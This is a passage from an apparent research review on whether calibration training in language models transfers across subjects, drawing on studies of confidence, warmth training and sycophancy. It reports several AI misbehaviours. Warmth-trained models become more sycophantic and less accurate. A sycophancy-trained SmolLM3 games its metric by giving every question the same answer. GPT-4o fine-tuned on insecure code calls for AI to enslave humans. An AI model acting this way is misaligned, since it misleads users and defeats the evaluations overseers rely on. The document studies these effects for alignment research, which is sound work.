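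An evaluator could find out by giving the autumn models a test like Know2Guess, which also counts the answers a model needlessly withholds. Before running it, the evaluator would record two forecasts for each model, one based only on ability, developer and difficulty, and one that also uses the AA-Omniscience guessing rate. If the second set of forecasts were clearly better, including for a generation of models left out of the fitting, that would be evidence, unavailable from the comparisons above, that the guessing rate helps predict behaviour on new tasks.

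## Testing whether training one behaviour changes others

A model's score on one task can predict its behaviour on a new task even if nothing inside the model connects the two, because the developer may have trained it well for both. An experiment can look for a connection by changing one behaviour and checking whether others change too. Suppose training a model to be calibrated on trivia also improves its calibration on law, while its accuracy stays the same. Neither general ability nor the developer's earlier training can explain the improvement, so the new training probably changed something that affects the model's confidence on both subjects.

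But better calibration on an untrained topic may be a trivial change. For example, a model might state 95% confidence in every answer and be right 60% of the time on trivia and 55% on law. Training on trivia might only teach it to say "60%" every time. Its ECE would fall from 0.35 to zero on trivia and from 0.40 to 0.05 on law. This would look like excellent transfer, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5, or chance, because it would still give right and wrong answers the same confidence.

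Researchers can use several controls to detect this:

- Train one copy of the model only to use the answer format, and treat that copy as the starting point.
- Train another copy with the confidence labels assigned at random, so that they say nothing about which answers are right.
- Train a third copy on the same questions without rewarding calibration.
- Measure AUROC as well as ECE, and include a test on which the model isn't overconfident, where lowering its confidence across the board would do harm.

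Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer each of a set of school arithmetic problems ten times, then trained it to state the share of its answers that were right. On new arithmetic problems, its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. When they trained it on random labels instead, its ECE fell to roughly 0.11, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the labels being right. The model may mostly have learned to state lower confidence. The comparison doesn't include AUROC, which would show how much the correct labels improved the model's ability to spot its mistakes.

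### Reasoning and retrieval

The strongest evidence against a single, general kind of confidence comes from *Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026). It divides tasks into two families: reasoning tasks, where the model works out an answer, and retrieval and copying tasks, where it has to find one. Confidence training on some reasoning tasks carried over to others, often improving calibration without reducing accuracy. Training on retrieval tasks also carried over to other retrieval tasks. But training on one family worsened both calibration and accuracy on the other.

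The researchers then split confidence into two parts, one for whether the reasoning is sound and one for whether the model has found the right evidence. After this change, the effects of ordinary fine-tuning carried over between the families. The split makes sense because the two kinds of answer go wrong in different ways. A model calculating a loan repayment may make a mistake in the third step, which checking the working could reveal. If it is instead looking up the repayment date in a contract, it may read the wrong clause, and rechecking the arithmetic would not catch that error.

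Jang and colleagues' results agree with the first half of this finding. After training on arithmetic, Llama's ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178 on competition mathematics and from 0.225 to 0.065 on school science questions. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 41% to 57%, which could by itself account for about half of the fall in ECE there. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ECE on competition mathematics fell from 0.379 to 0.259 but AUROC stayed at 0.60, so the training lowered the model's confidence without improving how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

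### Studies that found wider transfer

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that confidence training does carry over to quite different tasks. They trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) on a mixture of exam questions, arithmetic and trivia. They asked each question ten times and calculated how often the model gave its most common answer. They then trained the model to state its accuracy at that level of consistency as its confidence. The training barely changed how many questions the models got right.

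In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on trivia using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The reward was the logarithm of the stated confidence when the answer was right, and the logarithm of one minus the confidence when wrong. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. They fixed each answer before training the confidence, so the model couldn't increase its reward by changing its answers.

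In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model stated its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. They rewarded the first estimate for matching the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the problem, and the second for predicting whether that particular answer was right.

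The table shows results on tasks that the researchers left out of training. The "before" figures in the CALIBER rows come from models that had already learned the answer format.

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini | Exams, arithmetic, trivia | Common misconceptions | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
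| | | Medicine | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| | | Law | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Trivia | Medicine | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| | | Common sense | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics | Graduate science | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| | | Trivia | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| | | Obscure facts | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
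| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics | Graduate science | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| | | Trivia | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.60 → 0.86 |
| | | Obscure facts | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.58 → 0.67 |

AUROC rose in nearly every row, so the models learned more than just to state lower confidence. The exception is the smaller CALIBER model on graduate science, where ECE fell by more than three-quarters but AUROC hardly changed.

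Finlay and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the 7B model only for right answers in mathematics. Its ECE on graduate science rose from 0.419 to 0.609, so more practice at mathematics can't explain the improvement seen with the calibration reward. They also swapped the two rewards, training each confidence towards the target meant for the other. On trivia, the 30B model's ECE was 0.256 with the rewards swapped and 0.111 with them the right way round. The format and training questions were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from what the model learned to estimate.

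One rival method, which trained only the confidence stated before reasoning, behaved much like the model that gives 60% confidence to every answer. On mathematics, the 30B version had an ECE of 0.023, almost the best result, but an AUROC of 0.508. On obscure facts, where the models were right only about 5% of the time, its ECE was 0.756.

### What the level of confidence depends on

In Steyvers and colleagues' study, discrimination carried over to new subjects more consistently than calibration did. AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06 on all three new subjects. ECE had fallen from 0.61 to 0.05 on exam questions and from 0.75 to 0.04 on arithmetic. On the new subjects it fell by only 0.03 on average, and it rose on one of them, common misconceptions.

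A further test suggests why. When the researchers trained the model to state its raw consistency, without converting it to accuracy, AUROC was about the same, but ECE on exam questions was 0.31 instead of 0.05. The model seems to learn which answers are doubtful from its own consistency, and how much to lower its confidence from its accuracy on the training questions. The right amount may be different for other questions. The researchers had left out many questions that the model always answered the same way, so it was wrong unusually often on the training set. The misconception questions offer only two answers, and the model was already fairly well calibrated on them, so training may have made it underconfident there. The unchanged ECE on common sense in *Rewarding Doubt* could have a similar cause, since ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

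### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also asked whether training carries over between two ways of expressing confidence about the same topics. In one, the model answers a question and rates its confidence. In the other, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to get right. If both rely on a single sense of certainty, training on one should improve the other.

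The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's results on subjects outside the training. Ratings are scored by AUROC, and comparisons by the share of pairs in which the model picked the question it answered more consistently. Chance is 0.5 for both.

| Test | Subject | Untrained | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
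| Rating | Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Rating | Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparing | Misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Comparing | Medicine | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Comparing | Law | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to rate its confidence improved its ratings even in unfamiliar subjects, but didn't improve its confidence comparisons. Training it to compare confidence didn't improve its ratings either. They conclude that the model learned two separate routines.

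That conclusion may be a little too strong. When the researchers scored comparisons by which question the model got right, the model trained only to rate improved from 0.66 to 0.74 in medicine and from 0.70 to 0.74 in law. It got worse on misconceptions, and their pooled estimate of the change was zero (95% interval −0.02 to 0.03). The model also rates an answer after giving it, but chooses between two questions before answering either. Part of the failure to transfer could therefore come from the difference between judging a question and judging an answer, the distinction *CALIBER* builds into its training.

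Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1 mini the best result in every row. It presumably also gave the model more examples, so we can't be sure that combining the tasks caused the improvement. With Llama 3.1, joint training improved ratings but did worse on comparisons than training on comparisons alone (0.66 against 0.69).

### How the results may fit together

The positive results and *Confidence is Not Universal* conflict less than they seem to. Trivia and obscure-fact questions require a model to recall something from training, with no passage to search. If the retrieval family consists mainly of tasks where the model must find evidence in a text, then *CALIBER* and *Rewarding Doubt* did not test transfer between recall and retrieval. Steyvers and colleagues' legal questions come closer to testing this, because many of them include a text to interpret. AUROC on the legal questions was only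 0.63, the lowest of the three new subjects. Steyvers and colleagues also trained on several kinds of question at once, and report that training on a single subject carried over less reliably, at least for comparisons.

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* gives another reason to expect limits on transfer. The researchers weakened models in different ways, such as cutting their reasoning short or damaging part of their memory, and also had them answer from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed sharply in calibration, depending on how they got their answers. A model that has learned to detect uncertainty in its own reasoning may therefore fail to detect it when the answer comes from a document.

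*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of a signal shared across subjects. Ni, Bi and colleagues used mathematics problems to train a small separate network to predict from Qwen3-8B's internal activity whether its answers were right, then applied the network to five sets of factual questions. The network's average ECE was 0.104, compared with 0.638 for the original model's stated confidence. Two methods that trained the model itself to state its confidence, also on mathematics, reached 0.354 and 0.483. So the model's internal activity contained information about its mistakes that carried over from mathematics to facts, and its trained confidence statements reflected only part of that information.

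A separate predictor isn't always better, though. In *Rewarding Doubt*, a predictor trained on trivia was less well calibrated on medical questions than the retrained model, with an expected calibration error of 0.210 against 0.115.

The shared signal may also mostly reflect how hard the questions are. Moran and Whiting found that models largely agree about which questions are hard, and a model could learn to report that difficulty in any subject without examining its own answer. *ADVICE* (2025) identifies this failure to consider the answer as a main cause of overconfidence, and improves calibration by training confidence to depend on the answer. Finlay and colleagues' two confidence figures allow a rough check. On the unfamiliar tasks, the answer had a fairly small effect on the 7B model's confidence, which rose by 5.0 points on average after a right answer and fell by 3.6 points after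 a wrong one.

### Training for warmth

All of these experiments train confidence and then measure it. If models had a broad trait of good judgment, changing one property, such as sycophancy, would also change others, such as truthfulness.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, provide the best-controlled evidence that training one behaviour can change others. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and disinformation prompts from MASK.

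The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points in error rate remained after adjusting for length. The strongest evidence comes from three of the models that the researchers trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone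 evidently did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

The evidence on sycophancy is weaker than the 11-point figure suggests. The warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so only the remaining 4 points or so can come from a greater tendency to accept the user's mistake. The training replies also contained validating language, which is close to sycophancy. Some of the apparent spread from one trait to another may therefore be the same behaviour that the researchers trained, measured under a different name.

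Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask whether such harms are inherent in warmth or come from the way researchers build the training data. They report that ordinary warmth training also makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful material. Their alternative pairs disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, to give the model examples of being kind without giving in. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Both results can be right, because a model may refuse a plain request and still comply after a more elaborate attempt.

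### Emergent misalignment

The most dramatic example of such spread is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour produces others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its replies were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned replies to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. It also gave more false answers than the original on TruthfulQA.

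In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was identical, the spread must depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, perhaps that it is the kind that deceives its users.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of internal activity linked to morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening it made an ordinary model give misaligned replies, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is more direct evidence of a shared cause than any correlation between benchmarks. But they also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, so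 the shared cause is easy to switch on and off. It is also a cause of bad conduct in general, and a model without it could still be poorly calibrated.

### From sycophancy to calibration

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) directly tests whether training a model to be sycophantic also changes its calibration. The researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then measured its calibration on exam questions outside the training. They compared it with the original model and with a copy fine-tuned on neutral material. The sycophantic model needed the largest correction to its confidence, and some of its error remained after statistical recalibration. However, the neutral copy learned by imitating examples, while the sycophantic model learned from rewards, so the training method might account for some of the difference. Rewarding wrong answers could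 also disturb a model's confidence directly, even if sycophancy and calibration have no general link.

Training against sycophancy can lower a model's sycophancy score without improving its judgment. In one variant tested in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the small model SmolLM3's sycophancy score fell from 0.21 early in training to exactly zero, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 76% to about 50%. Both scores fell because the model had started giving the same answer to every question, regardless of the user's opinion or the correct answer.

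None of these experiments trains a model to be honest under pressure, as MASK measures it, and then tests its calibration or its response to good arguments. A suitable experiment would train several models to say what they believe even when a prompt rewards lying, and would train copies of them on the same prompts to write in a different style. It would then compare the two groups on calibration and on how they respond to evidence and to disagreement without evidence.

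### What a trained model reveals about an untrained one

Even a clear result from that experiment wouldn't establish a trait in models that nobody had retrained. Suppose four models are overconfident by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points on trivia, and by 20, 40, 10 and 30 points on law. The correlation between the two subjects is zero, so a buyer can't use a model's trivia score to predict how it will do on law. If training on trivia then halves every model's overconfidence on both subjects, the training has transferred fully to law, but the correlation is still zero. A developer that trains its models separately for trivia and law can also make the two scores correlate, even if further training on trivia wouldn't change their overconfidence on law.

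Training can also create a connection between behaviours. Steyvers and colleagues found little transfer between rating and comparing until they trained GPT-4.1 mini on both, and they suggest that joint training gave the model a partly shared way of judging uncertainty. Retraining, like telling a model to be open-minded, shows how a model can be made to behave, which may differ from how it behaves by default.

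Researchers could connect the two questions by testing a few dozen unrelated models on trivia and law, then giving every model the same confidence training on trivia. If the models' errors on the two subjects were correlated before training, after adjusting for ability, and the models that improved most on trivia also improved most on law, a common cause would be a good explanation for both results. The experiments so far have mostly used one to five models each, which is enough to show that the effects of training can spread to other subjects but too few to test for a common cause.
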